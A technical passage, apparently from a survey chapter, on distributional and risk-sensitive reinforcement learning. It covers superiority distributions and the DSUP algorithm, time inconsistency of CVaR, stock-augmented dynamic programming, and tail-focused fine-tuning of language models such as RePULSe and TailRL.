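Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how much data the quantile approach needs. They assume a small set of states and actions and a simulator that can produce n samples for each pair. The error at any percentile then has two parts:

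- **Sampling error** is roughly proportional to √(m/n) for m quantiles. Halving it takes four times as much data.
- **Approximation error** is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in return over a stretch of 1/(2m) in percentile level.

More quantiles reduce the second error but require more data to control the first. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the quantile representation is statistically efficient, meaning that with enough data, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. The constants can still be large, however. The one for sampling error grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

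Their assumptions also exclude the most dangerous cases. They require rewards to vary continuously, so that the return distribution has no gaps, but Policy B's returns have a gap of 32 between a crash and a success. Near the crash probability, an arbitrarily small change in percentile level can change the return by 32, and the limit on approximation error doesn't shrink as m grows. Their confidence intervals apply to averages of smooth functions of the return, which excludes the probability of falling below a threshold. None of these guarantees covers a deep neural network whose policy changes as it learns.

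### One curve for each action

Even perfect learning would give only a separate return curve for each action or policy, because the distributional Bellman equation equates the distributions of two quantities but does not specify how the returns of different actions are jointly distributed.

IQN does not supply a pairing between the returns of two actions, though it can appear to. If an engineer enters the same level τ for both actions, subtracts one output from the other, and repeats this for many levels, the result is the same-rank coupling, because τ is a percentile and not a shared event such as a wet floor. Drawing a separate level for each action gives the independent coupling. As the ten-value example showed, these two couplings can give very different harm probabilities, and neither has to be the real one. An algorithm that learns the distribution of D has to get the pairing from another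 source.

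## The superiority distribution as a learnable difference

Many learning algorithms measure how much a single action matters by its advantage, which is the expected return from taking the action now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout. According to *Generalized Advantage Estimation for Distributional Policy Gradients* (2025), the advantage gives the lowest variance of the usual signals for adjusting a policy. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) replaces the advantage, a single number, with a distribution called the superiority.

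Here, the baseline A is the current policy. The candidate B takes one chosen action for a short interval of length h and then follows A. The superiority is a version of the difference D between their returns. Because the superiority depends only on the two return curves, an algorithm can learn it from ordinary experience.

### Two axioms for the difference

A coupled difference representation is any distribution of D that some coupling of the two returns produces. Each of the four couplings in the ten-value example gives one. The first axiom requires the superiority to be a coupled difference representation, so its mean always equals the ordinary advantage.

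The second axiom applies when the policy would take the chosen action throughout the interval anyway. A and B then behave identically, and the axiom requires the superiority to be a fixed number, which must be zero because the means are equal.

The independent coupling violates this axiom. If we compare the ten-value policy A with an independent copy of itself, the variance of the difference is twice the variance of A's outcomes, and the copy does worse in 45% of episodes. The copy does worse in those cases because we are comparing different episodes, since the behaviour hasn't changed.

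Only one coupling of a distribution with itself makes the difference zero every time. It pairs each return with an equal return, which is what the same-rank coupling does when the two distributions are identical. Wiltzer and colleagues prove this and then use the same-rank coupling for every action:

superiority = F_B⁻¹(u) − F_A⁻¹(u), with u drawn evenly from 0 to 1

The proof covers only identical distributions, and other rules satisfy both axioms. One such rule pairs as many equal returns as possible and then pairs the rest in rank order. In the ten-value example, this rule gives a tie 90% of the time and a gain of 10 otherwise, while the superiority is always +1.

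Wiltzer and colleagues also suggest, as a heuristic, that the same-rank coupling preserves more features of the two return curves because it gives the smallest spread. A small spread makes a quantity easier to learn, but it doesn't show which outcomes really occur together.

### Why short intervals need rescaling

If a robot makes a thousand decisions a second, each one barely affects the return, so a small estimation error can reverse the ranking of two actions. The difference between the actions' mean returns shrinks in proportion to h, the time between decisions. Leemon Baird therefore proposed learning the advantage divided by h in 1993, and Tallec and colleagues later adapted the idea to deep networks as Deep Advantage Updating (DAU).

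The rest of the distribution shrinks more slowly. In a simulation by Wiltzer and colleagues, an agent starts at position 0 and collects reward at a rate equal to its position for 10 units of time. Under the policy, the agent stays still, so its return is always 0. The other action makes the agent drift at speed 10, with added random motion, for a time h. The agent then stays where it is for the rest of the episode.

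The drift moves the agent by 10h. The random motion has a standard deviation of √h, because its variance builds up in proportion to time. The agent earns reward from its new position for about 10 units of time, so its return has a mean of about 100h and a standard deviation of about 10√h. Each cell below gives the mean, then the standard deviation:

| Interval h | Difference | Divided by h | Divided by √h |
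|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 1 | 100, 100 | 10, 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01, 0.1 | 100, 1,000 | 1, 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001, 0.01 | 100, 10,000 | 0.1, 10 |

As h shrinks, dividing by h keeps the mean steady but makes the standard deviation grow without limit, while dividing by √h keeps the standard deviation steady but lets the mean shrink. Either rescaling changes the size of the numbers a network has to produce but adds no information, since the ratio of mean to standard deviation is the same across each row. With each step down the table, a learner needs 100 times as many samples to estimate the mean with the same relative accuracy.

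Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions shrinks at least as fast as √h, provided episodes have a finite length and rewards don't change too sharply with the state. They also prove that in some environments the distance shrinks no faster than this. In a fully deterministic task it does shrink faster, because it is just the difference in means, which shrinks like h. The theory assumes that rewards depend on the state but not directly on the action.

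### The DSUP algorithm

The learning algorithm, DSUP(q), extends QR-DQN, which represents a return distribution by a list of quantiles. One network, θ, estimates 100 quantiles of the policy's return from each state. Another, φ, produces 100 numbers for each action. An update has four steps:

1. Calculate a risk measure, such as the mean or CVaR, from each action's φ values, and call the action with the highest score a*.
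2. Predict the return quantiles for the recorded action a as θ(state) + h^q × (φ(a) − φ(a*)).
3. Calculate the target as h × reward + γ^h × θ(next state), using the final payoff instead of θ if the episode has ended.
4. Adjust both networks with QR-DQN's smoothed quantile loss.

Subtracting φ(a*) makes the superiority of the preferred action zero, as the second axiom requires for a policy that always takes that action. The algorithm uses the √h scaling when q = 1/2 and Baird's scaling when q = 1. With the √h scaling at h = 0.0001, a φ difference of 10 changes the predicted return by 0.1. A variant called DAU+DSUP(1/2) adds a separate estimate of the advantage to keep the mean steady as well.

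The loss compares each action's predicted return curve only with sampled returns for that action, so training never tests whether the same-rank coupling is correct.

### Option-trading results

In the main experiment, an agent decides when to exercise a financial option. The price x starts at 1. Exercising ends the episode and pays 1 − x if the price is below 1, or nothing otherwise. If the agent hasn't exercised after 100 units of time, the simulator does so. Prices follow a standard random model fitted to data from ten stocks between 2016 and 2019, with earlier data for training and later data for testing. The results are averages over the ten stocks and ten random seeds.

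Wiltzer and colleagues compared three versions of DSUP with QR-DQN and DAU at a range of decision frequencies. They increased the number of training interactions at higher frequencies but kept the number of network updates the same. They published the scores as plots, without a table of values:

| Method | Scaling | Result when maximising the mean return |
|---|---|---|
| DSUP(1/2) | √h | Best at all but the two lowest frequencies, and close to the best there |
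| DSUP(1) | h | Almost identical to DAU |
| DAU | h, mean only | Less consistent than DSUP(1/2) |
| DAU+DSUP(1/2) | √h, plus the advantage | Inconsistent and sometimes poor |
| QR-DQN | None | Below DSUP(1/2) at all but the two lowest frequencies |

The comparison between DSUP(1/2) and DSUP(1) is the most informative because they differ only in scaling. DSUP(1/2), which has a steady spread and a small mean, performed better than DSUP(1), which has a steady mean and a very large spread. Wiltzer and colleagues think the tested frequencies were low enough for DSUP(1/2) to detect the differences in means, but high enough for noise to disrupt the methods that estimate a rescaled advantage.

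Exercising at the start always pays 0, the lowest possible return, so holding is the better action. In the curves learned at 35 decisions per unit of time, or up to 3,500 per episode, DSUP(1/2) clearly separated the two actions, while QR-DQN had difficulty distinguishing them. DSUP(1/2) also outperformed QR-DQN at this frequency when both chose actions by CVaR.

All of this evidence comes from one simulated task with two actions. None of the runs used a different coupling, so the results support the √h scaling but not the choice of coupling.

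### Does superiority rank actions correctly?

In a paper presented at NeurIPS in December 2024, Wiltzer and colleagues state a theorem that would make the superiority a safe basis for choosing actions. Under the theorem, the action whose superiority has the highest risk score is also the action whose return has the highest risk score. This holds for the mean, CVaR and any other measure that is a weighted average of quantiles.

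The preprint's proof treats F_B⁻¹(u) − F_A⁻¹(u) as the quantile function of the superiority and applies the weights to each term separately. The superiority's score is then B's score minus A's. Since A's score is the same for every action, subtracting it can't change the ranking.

However, the proof holds only if the difference between the two quantile functions is non-decreasing in u for every action. The difference can decrease as u rises, even though neither quantile function does. Where it decreases, u is no longer the percentile of the difference.

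Suppose the policy's return is evenly spread from 0 to 2, so its quantile function is 2u. Action 1 gives a return evenly spread from 0 to 1, and action 2 always gives 0.4.

| | Current policy | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile function of the return | 2u | u | 0.4 |
| Difference from the policy | 0 | −u | 0.4 − 2u |
| Range of the superiority | 0 | −1 to 0 | −1.6 to 0.4 |
| CVaR of the return at 10% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
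| CVaR of the superiority at 10% | 0 | −0.95 | −1.5 |

Action 2 ranks higher by returns but lower by superiority than action 1, so the theorem is false as stated. If the policy's current action is also available, it ranks above both, with a superiority of 0. An agent that ranked actions by superiority would therefore keep its current behaviour, although switching to action 2 would raise its CVaR from 0.1 to 0.4.

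The ranking changes because the two CVaRs average over different episodes. Both differences fall as u rises, so the worst values of the superiority occur at the policy's highest returns. The CVaR of action 2's superiority measures how much return action 2 gives up when the policy would have done very well. It doesn't include the bad outcomes that action 2 prevents.

Shorter intervals don't solve this. If both differences shrink to a hundredth of their size, action 2 still has the higher CVaR of returns (0.103 against 0.0995), and action 1 still has the higher CVaR of superiority (−0.0095 against −0.015).

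The ranking by means is always correct, because the mean of D doesn't depend on the coupling. For CVaR, the theorem holds if the gap between any two percentiles of the return is at least as large under every action as under the policy. An action that makes returns more predictable violates this condition, and a risk-averse agent often looks for such an action.

### What DSUP does with the ranking

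DSUP ranks actions by their φ values. Its pseudocode treats an action's 100 values as equally likely outcomes, so CVaR at 10% averages the ten lowest, wherever they appear in the list. This can leave the algorithm with two different solutions. Suppose only actions 1 and 2 are available and h = 1:

| | θ | φ for action 1 | φ for action 2 | CVaR of φ at 10% | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
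| First solution | u | 0 | 0.4 − u | 0 and −0.55 | 1 |
| Second solution | 0.4 | u | 0.4 | 0.05 and 0.4 | 2 |

Both solutions predict the two actions' return curves perfectly, so they have the same training loss. An agent that reached the first solution would keep choosing action 1, even though that action's CVaR is only 0.05.

A simple remedy is to average the ten φ values at the lowest percentile levels without sorting them first. In the first solution, action 2 would then score 0.35 and action 1 0, so the agent would switch to action 2. The unsorted average equals the difference between two return scores, apart from the scaling and a term that is the same for every action. It therefore ranks actions correctly, but it is no longer the CVaR of the superiority.

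The option-trading task includes comparisons of the problematic kind. Exercising gives a certain payoff, while the return from holding is random. If the policy chooses to hold, the superiority of exercising falls as u rises. The CVaR of that superiority is the certain payoff minus the average of the *best* tenth of returns from holding, but a ranking by returns would use the worst tenth. DSUP(1/2) did well on this task anyway, perhaps because its networks reached solutions like the second one above.

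### Same rank and same episode

Even with a correct ranking, the superiority wouldn't measure how the actions' returns would differ in the same episode. Kaya, Ghasemi and Hashemi (2026), in *Joint MDPs and Reinforcement Learning in Coupled-Dynamics Environments*, give an example in which a fair coin determines the rewards of two actions. The first action earns 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the second earns the reverse. Their return distributions are identical, so the same-rank difference is always 0. But on every toss one action earns 1 more than the other, and switching from the first to the second lowers the reward half the time.

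The actual pairing satisfies both superiority axioms here. If the policy takes the first action, comparing that action with itself on the same toss gives the required 0, and the axioms do not require 0 for the second action. The same-rank coupling is therefore a convention for subtracting two curves.

An earlier method, quantile credit assignment, uses a similar convention. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), it treats a return's percentile as the agent's level of "luck". It credits an action with its return at that level, minus the average return of the policy's possible actions at the same level. In the coin example, a return of 1 counts as equally lucky for both actions, although the toss that is lucky for one is unlucky for the other. Wiltzer and colleagues note that the method's designers wanted to reduce variance, which doesn't require the pairing to be real.

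Kaya and colleagues instead make the pairing part of the environment. Their joint MDP gives a table of rewards and next states for all the actions under the same random disturbance, such as the same surge in demand. A simulator can supply this table. For two actions a and b in the same state, the average product of their returns then obeys a recursion:

E[G_a G_b] = E[R_a R_b + γR_a G_b′ + γR_b G_a′ + γ²G_a′ G_b′]

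Here R is an action's reward and G′ is the return from the next state. Repeated updates converge to the correct average products. The variance of D can then be calculated from these averages and the means and variances of the two returns. If the coin example ends after one toss, the average product is 0 and the variance of D is 1, whereas the same-rank coupling gives a variance of 0.

The two simulated futures share new disturbances while they are in the same state but have independent randomness when their states differ, so a heatwave that affects both for a week would have to be part of the state. The method learns only averages of powers and products of returns, not the whole difference curve, so it doesn't give the harm probability.

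## Choosing a policy for its tail

An agent that maximises the mean return can work backwards from the end of a task, finding the best last action in each state, then the best action before that, and so on. This works because a plan with the highest mean from the start also has the highest mean from every later state it can reach. The CVaR of the total return lacks this property, so an agent that always takes the action with the best CVaR of the remaining return can end up with a poor CVaR overall.

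### A gamble in two steps

Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal chance. It can then accept or decline a gamble that adds 4 with probability 0.7 and subtracts 6 with probability 0.3. The agent wants to maximise CVaR at 50%, the average of the worst half of outcomes.

| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble only after 0 | −6 (15%), 4 (35%), 10 (50%) | 5.5 | 1 |
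| Gamble only after 10 | 0 (50%), 4 (15%), 14 (35%) | 5.5 | 0 |
| Always gamble | −6 (15%), 4 (50%), 14 (35%) | 6 | 1 |

The agent should gamble after a 0. The outcomes that follow a 0 make up the worst half, and the gamble raises their average from 0 to 1. After a 10 it can gamble or not, because even a lost gamble leaves a total of 4.

Now suppose the agent receives 0 and recalculates CVaR at 50% for the remaining reward. The worst half of the gamble consists of −6 with probability 0.3 and 4 with probability 0.2, which averages −2. Declining gives 0, so the agent declines. If it always recalculates this way, its CVaR from the start is 0 instead of 1.

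Both calculations use the same gamble and the same risk level. But the calculation at the start includes the outcomes in which the agent receives 10, and these fill the better half. The later calculation excludes them, so both the better half and the worse half come from the gamble itself. This conflict between a plan and its later re-evaluation is called time inconsistency.

### Static and nested risk

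A static risk measure applies once, to the distribution of the total return from the start. A nested risk measure applies at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of everything after it:

ρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + γρ(R₃ + …)))

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines a risk measure as time-consistent if it meets the following condition. When two plans give the same reward now, and the first is at least as good as the second in every situation that could arise at the next step, the first must also be at least as good now. Static CVaR violates this condition in the example. At step two, declining has a better CVaR than gambling after either first reward, yet always gambling has the better CVaR when judged from the start. Under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form.

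A nested measure makes planning easier, since some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the agent can work backwards as it would for the mean. But the resulting number is hard to interpret. In the example, the nested CVaR of always gambling at the 50% level is −2, which is the average of the worst quarter of totals rather than the worst half. The risk aversion compounds because CVaR at 50% can double the weight of an outcome at each step, so ten nested steps can multiply the weight of one unlucky path by 1,024.

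Learning can also become harder. Ruszczyński and Zhang study a nested measure that draws N possible next states and takes the average value of the worst one. Their upper bound on the learning algorithm's regret grows in proportion to N to the power H − 1, where H is the number of steps in the task. With N = 2, this factor is 512 for ten steps and more than 500,000 for twenty. The algorithm may do much better than this bound, but the bound guarantees little for long tasks.

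Static CVaR has a clear meaning, but the agent must follow a plan that may look wrong halfway through. Moghimi and Ku calculate the risk level the plan implies at each later step. In the example, the worst half of totals contains everything that follows a 0 and nothing that follows a 10, so the 50% level becomes 100% after a 0. At that level CVaR is the mean, which is why the agent gambles. In a less extreme example of theirs, a level of 40% becomes 50% in one state and 25% in a better one. The agent reaches these states with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the average is still 40%. An agent with a static measure therefore tends to become more cautious after good luck.

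This behaviour suits a trader whose employer looks only at the year's total, but it is harder to defend if each stage's result affects a different person.

In each state, many distributional agents instead take the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR, as IQN can. Moghimi and Ku cite a proof by Lim and Malik that the resulting policies need not be optimal for either the static measure or the nested one.

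### Keeping track of the reward so far

At a level of 60%, the best plan in the example is to gamble only after a 0, which gives a CVaR of 2.5. Always gambling gives 1.5, and never gambling gives about 1.7. The agent therefore has to remember its first reward, like the delivery robot in the earlier example. In a longer task, it might seem to need its whole history.

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the agent needs to remember only one extra number. They used the formula for CVaR given earlier, which is the maximum, over all targets b, of b minus 1/α times the average shortfall below b. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall, and all it needs to remember about its past is its distance from the target. It solves this problem for many targets and picks the best one.

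Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the extra number the stock. It starts at −b, and after each reward r it changes from c to

(c + r)/γ

The division by γ expresses the stock in units of the next step's reward, which counts for less from the start.

At the 50% level considered earlier, with a target of 4 and no discounting, the stock after a first reward of 0 is −4. Declining leaves a shortfall of 4. Gambling leaves no shortfall with probability 0.7 and a shortfall of 10 with probability 0.3, for an average of 3, so the agent gambles. A first reward of 0 occurs half the time, so the overall average shortfall is 1.5 and the CVaR is 4 − 1.5/0.5 = 1. With a target of 0, the agent would decline, because only the gamble could leave it short. An agent that searched too narrow a range of targets would therefore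 miss the better plan.

### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming works backwards through a task. Ávila Pires and colleagues study a distributional version that keeps a whole return distribution for every combination of state and stock. At each step, it chooses the action whose distribution of stock plus return has the highest score. They prove that the method works for every task of limited length if and only if the score meets two conditions.

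The score must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does so when the starting point is random. It must also be indifferent to discounting, meaning that multiplying two returns by γ never reverses their order.

CVaR fails the mixture condition, as the earlier coin-flip example showed, so the method can't maximise it directly, even with the stock. It instead minimises the average shortfall, which always meets the mixture condition because it is an expected utility. A separate search chooses the target.

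For tasks that never end, Ávila Pires and colleagues add a third condition, that a small change in the distribution changes the score at most proportionally. This condition is sufficient, but they don't know whether it is necessary.

| Objective | Limited length, no discounting | Limited length, discounting | Endless, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average shortfall below a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
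| Average distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Maximizing the probability of exceeding a target can fail because the agent procrastinates. Suppose an agent needs a total above 0. It can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. A discounted reward is still above 0, so waiting once doesn't lower the probability of exceeding the target, provided the agent takes the reward later. The same is true at every step, so the algorithm may return a policy that waits forever.

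Without the stock, the list is much shorter. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit Marthe and co-workers with showing that only the mean and exponential utilities remain when episodes have limited length and rewards are not discounted.

The stock also lets one agent pursue different goals. If each apple is worth 1 and the agent minimises its distance from the target, a starting stock of −3 makes it collect three apples and a stock of −2 makes it collect two. Ávila Pires and colleagues combined the idea with QR-DQN and trained a single agent that could reach a range of chosen scores in the Atari game Pong.

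### A reward at every step

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives nothing until the end, when it learns its final shortfall. It is then hard to tell which of many actions helped. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread this signal over the whole episode:

step reward = shortfall before the step − shortfall after it

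With a target of 4, receiving 10 at step one earns +4 and receiving 0 earns nothing. After a 0, winning the gamble earns +4 and losing it earns −6. Like the increases in utility described earlier, these rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

The change also keeps the estimates from converging to zero. In the older version, the only bounded estimate that satisfies the Bellman equation is zero everywhere, so a learner that starts with bounded estimates would converge to zero and learn nothing about risk. In the new version, each update shrinks the error by a factor of γ from any bounded starting point.

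Muni and colleagues also prove that only stocks within a known range matter. Ávila Pires and colleagues had left the range of targets to be judged case by case. The computer still has to divide the range of stocks into a grid. In the worst case, the resulting error in CVaR is γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing, or 1,980 times for γ = 0.99 and α = 5%.

One training run covers every risk level, because the agent can replay each step as if it had started with any other stock. Muni and colleagues tested this in a grid world with unreliable steering, where the penalty is 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater. They trained with ten random seeds and ran each policy 10,000 times. At low values of α, the learned policies had a higher CVaR than a policy trained for the mean, and they entered fewer craters. The more cautious policies took a longer route and used more fuel. The experiments used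 tables of values, and the method still needs testing with neural networks.

### The price in mean return

Moghimi and Ku's QR-SRM extends the approach to spectral risk measures, such as a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. Searching over every possible target would take too long for these measures, so the algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current targets and resetting the targets to the quantiles of that policy's return.

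A round never lowers the score, but the algorithm can stop before it finds the best policy. In the two-step example, suppose it begins with a policy that never gambles. The 50% quantile of that policy's return is 0, so the target becomes 0, and the agent then declines the gamble after a 0. The CVaR stays at 0, although a search over targets would find the plan with a CVaR of 1.

Moghimi and Ku tested QR-SRM on simulated trading of an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and on landing a spacecraft in wind. The table gives average scores across seeds. "Static CVaR" is a method from the textbook by Bellemare and co-authors, and "stepwise CVaR" reapplies the measure in every state.

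| Method and objective | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR at 20% | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Static CVaR | 0.64 | −0.27 | 11.9 | −19.1 |
| Stepwise CVaR | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |

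In the trading task, switching QR-SRM's objective from the mean to CVaR lowers the mean return by 61%. The mixed objective lowers it by only 22% and achieves more than half of the improvement in CVaR. Stepwise CVaR has the best score in the worst 20% of outcomes, but its lead over QR-SRM is within the variation between seeds, and its mean return is 29% lower.

In the lander task, the agent trained on the mixed objective had a better CVaR than the agent trained for CVaR alone. One likely reason is "blindness to success", in which an agent trained for CVaR alone gets no credit when it starts to land well now and then, because those landings fall outside the worst 20%. This ranking is uncertain, however, because the standard deviation of CVaR between seeds was as high as 32 points.

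*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compares static and stepwise measures more directly. On a similar trading task, Moghimi and Ku trained two versions of one algorithm that differed only in how they applied an exponential spectral measure. The stepwise version was more conservative and had a lower mean return. With CVaR at 20% as the objective, their static method matched a stepwise competitor's CVaR and had a higher mean return. The same pattern appeared when the agents learned only from recorded data that included good trading.

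### The bad tail of a language model

A language model is also a policy. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and a separate reward model usually scores the result. Developers mostly train for the average score, which does little about rare bad responses once training is under way. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training has fewer chances to make them less likely. A failure that occurs once in a million responses might never appear in training, but a billion user queries would produce about a thousand such failures.

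Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-scoring responses that the main model might still give. It then makes the main model less likely to give them, while also training it as usual to increase average reward. In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (short pieces of text), which let them calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods cut this probability quickly but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower probability, with nearly the same average reward. It has to sample from both models, so for the same number of samples it makes half as many updates to the main one.

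Another approach is to train for CVaR. RA-RLHF (Chaudhary et al., 2024) does this with a risk level fixed before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) makes the level an input, so a user can ask for more caution without retraining. A small network converts the chosen level into a blend of five sets of adjustments to the model, which add about 1% to its size. Another network predicts, for each prompt, the threshold below which a response falls in the worst α share.

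They trained at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at the levels in between. The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, very small by current standards, and others used models of up to 8 billion. The table gives CVaR scores for the small model. "Harmlessness" comes from a harm-scoring model, and "film reviews" is the estimated probability that a generated review is positive.

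| | Harmlessness, 20% | Harmlessness, 80% | Film reviews, 20% | Film reviews, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk level given only in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| RA-RLHF fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate RA-RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
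| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model scores almost as well as a set of models trained separately for each level. But on harmlessness, the model fixed at 10% does too, scoring 9.14 at the 80% level. Caution barely lowers the score there, so the option to reduce it is of little use. The trade-off is larger for film reviews, although the scores vary by about 0.2 between seeds.

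The objective can also hide very bad responses to a few prompts, because Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Suppose a model always gives a response scored −10 to one prompt in a hundred and a response scored 0 to the rest. The average of the separate CVaRs is −0.1 at any level, but the worst 1% of all responses average −10. A developer worried about a few dangerous prompts needs the CVaR over all responses together.

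### The good tail and best-of-k

A low-scoring response matters less if nobody has to use it. A programmer can ask a model for 100 versions of a program, test them all, and keep the fastest one that works. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that the search for new algorithms is similar, and show how to maximise the average of the *best* α share of returns.

With k independent attempts, the best score is at most t only if every attempt scores at most t, which has probability (1 − S(t))ᵏ. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected best score is therefore

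best-of-k = ∫ [1 − (1 − S(t))ᵏ] dt, from 0 to 1

When S(t) is small, the expression in brackets is close to k × S(t), so extra attempts multiply the contribution of rare high scores. They add almost nothing when S(t) is near 1. Suppose one model always scores 0.1, while a second scores 1 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.1, but with ten attempts the expected best score is 0.1 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

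*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces TailRL, a method that trains on the tail function S(t) at every threshold. It maximises the area under log S(t), ∫ log S(t) dt, whereas the mean score is the area under S(t) itself. Raising the probability of exceeding some threshold from 1% to 2% therefore counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Because log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k over all k ≥ 1, the objective is also, apart from a constant, a sum of best-of-k scores weighted by 1/k. This means developers don't have to decide in advance how many attempts users will make.

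In practice the algorithm works with a group of attempts. At each threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts that exceed it. For scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9:

- All three attempts share the credit up to 0.2, so each gets 0.067.
- The two higher attempts share the credit from 0.2 to 0.4, so each gets another 0.1.
- The highest attempt gets all the credit from 0.4 to 0.9, another 0.5.

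The highest-scoring attempt gets 74% of the credit, compared with 60% if credit were proportional to the score. Group size also changes the objective. A group of one attempt gives ordinary training on the mean, and larger groups bring in best-of-k for larger k.

The experiments compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that also trains on the mean reward:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawing a box around an object in a photo | With 16 attempts per image in training, TailRL beat both alternatives with 1,024 |
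| Finding the shortest path through a maze | TailRL learned from starting success rates as low as 0.01%, where the alternatives failed to learn reliably |
| Clicking the right place on a screen | TailRL needed 8 attempts (smaller model) or 4 (larger model) to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024 |
| Speeding up a program | The best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original, against 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO |

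On the maze task, the methods performed similarly once the starting policy succeeded more often. On the screen task, TailRL and RLOO had similar success rates with a single attempt.

In the last task, a correct program earned a reward based on its speed-up, and an incorrect one earned nothing. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which is safe and earns a reward of 1, and more than 98% of their attempts were correct. TailRL produced more incorrect programs, but its mean reward rose to 2.92. This was higher than the mean reward of the alternatives, which were trained to maximize it, so even a developer who cared only about the mean would have preferred TailRL. Much of its advantage here must therefore come from better exploration.

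TailRL's tolerance for failure would be dangerous where failures can't be discarded. Policy A always returns 10, while policy B returns 12 or crashes and returns −20. By mean return, B is better only if it crashes in less than 6.25% of episodes. Under TailRL's objective for groups of 16 attempts, B is better at any crash rate below about 19%. In the limit of very large groups, B is better at any crash rate below 100%, because A has zero probability of returning more than 10 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

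*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang et al., 2025) is also meant to help models succeed more often within k attempts, but its objective gives extra weight to low scores and ignores the highest ones. The low scores mostly come from hard questions. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 28%, and raising the solve rate to 3% increases that chance to 62%. Raising the solve rate on an easy question from 90% to 95% leaves the chance almost unchanged. Improving the lower tail of scores across questions can therefore make the best of several attempts more likely to succeed.

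An answer to a maths question is either right or wrong, so its score has only two possible values. RiskPO therefore groups several questions into a bundle and uses the number of correct answers as the score. When every attempt at a question fails, GRPO gets no training signal from it. RiskPO makes all answers in low-scoring bundles less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. The signal is noisy, since a correct answer in a low-scoring bundle gets the same penalty as the wrong ones. Ren and colleagues report higher success rates than GRPO in mathematics, multimodal reasoning and programming, whether the model gets one attempt or several.

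### Improving the tail without protecting the baseline's successes

Nearly all these methods shape the return curve of one policy and, unlike the penalties on harm described earlier, don't control its difference from a baseline. In the two-step example, suppose the baseline never gambles, the candidate gambles after a 0, and both receive the same first reward. The candidate raises the CVaR of the return at 50% from 0 to 1. But its difference from the baseline, D, is −6 with probability 0.15, 0 with probability 0.5 and +4 with probability 0.35, so the CVaR of D at 50% is −1.8.

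With a simulator, an engineer could apply the same methods to D. The baseline would have to run alongside the candidate under the same random events, and the state would have to include the baseline's situation. Each step's reward would be the candidate's reward minus the baseline's, so the stock would measure how far ahead or behind the candidate was. An agent trained this way to maximise CVaR at 50% would decline the gamble after a 0, because the baseline's total of 0 would no longer count as a bad outcome.

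## Estimating the curves and their tails from limited data

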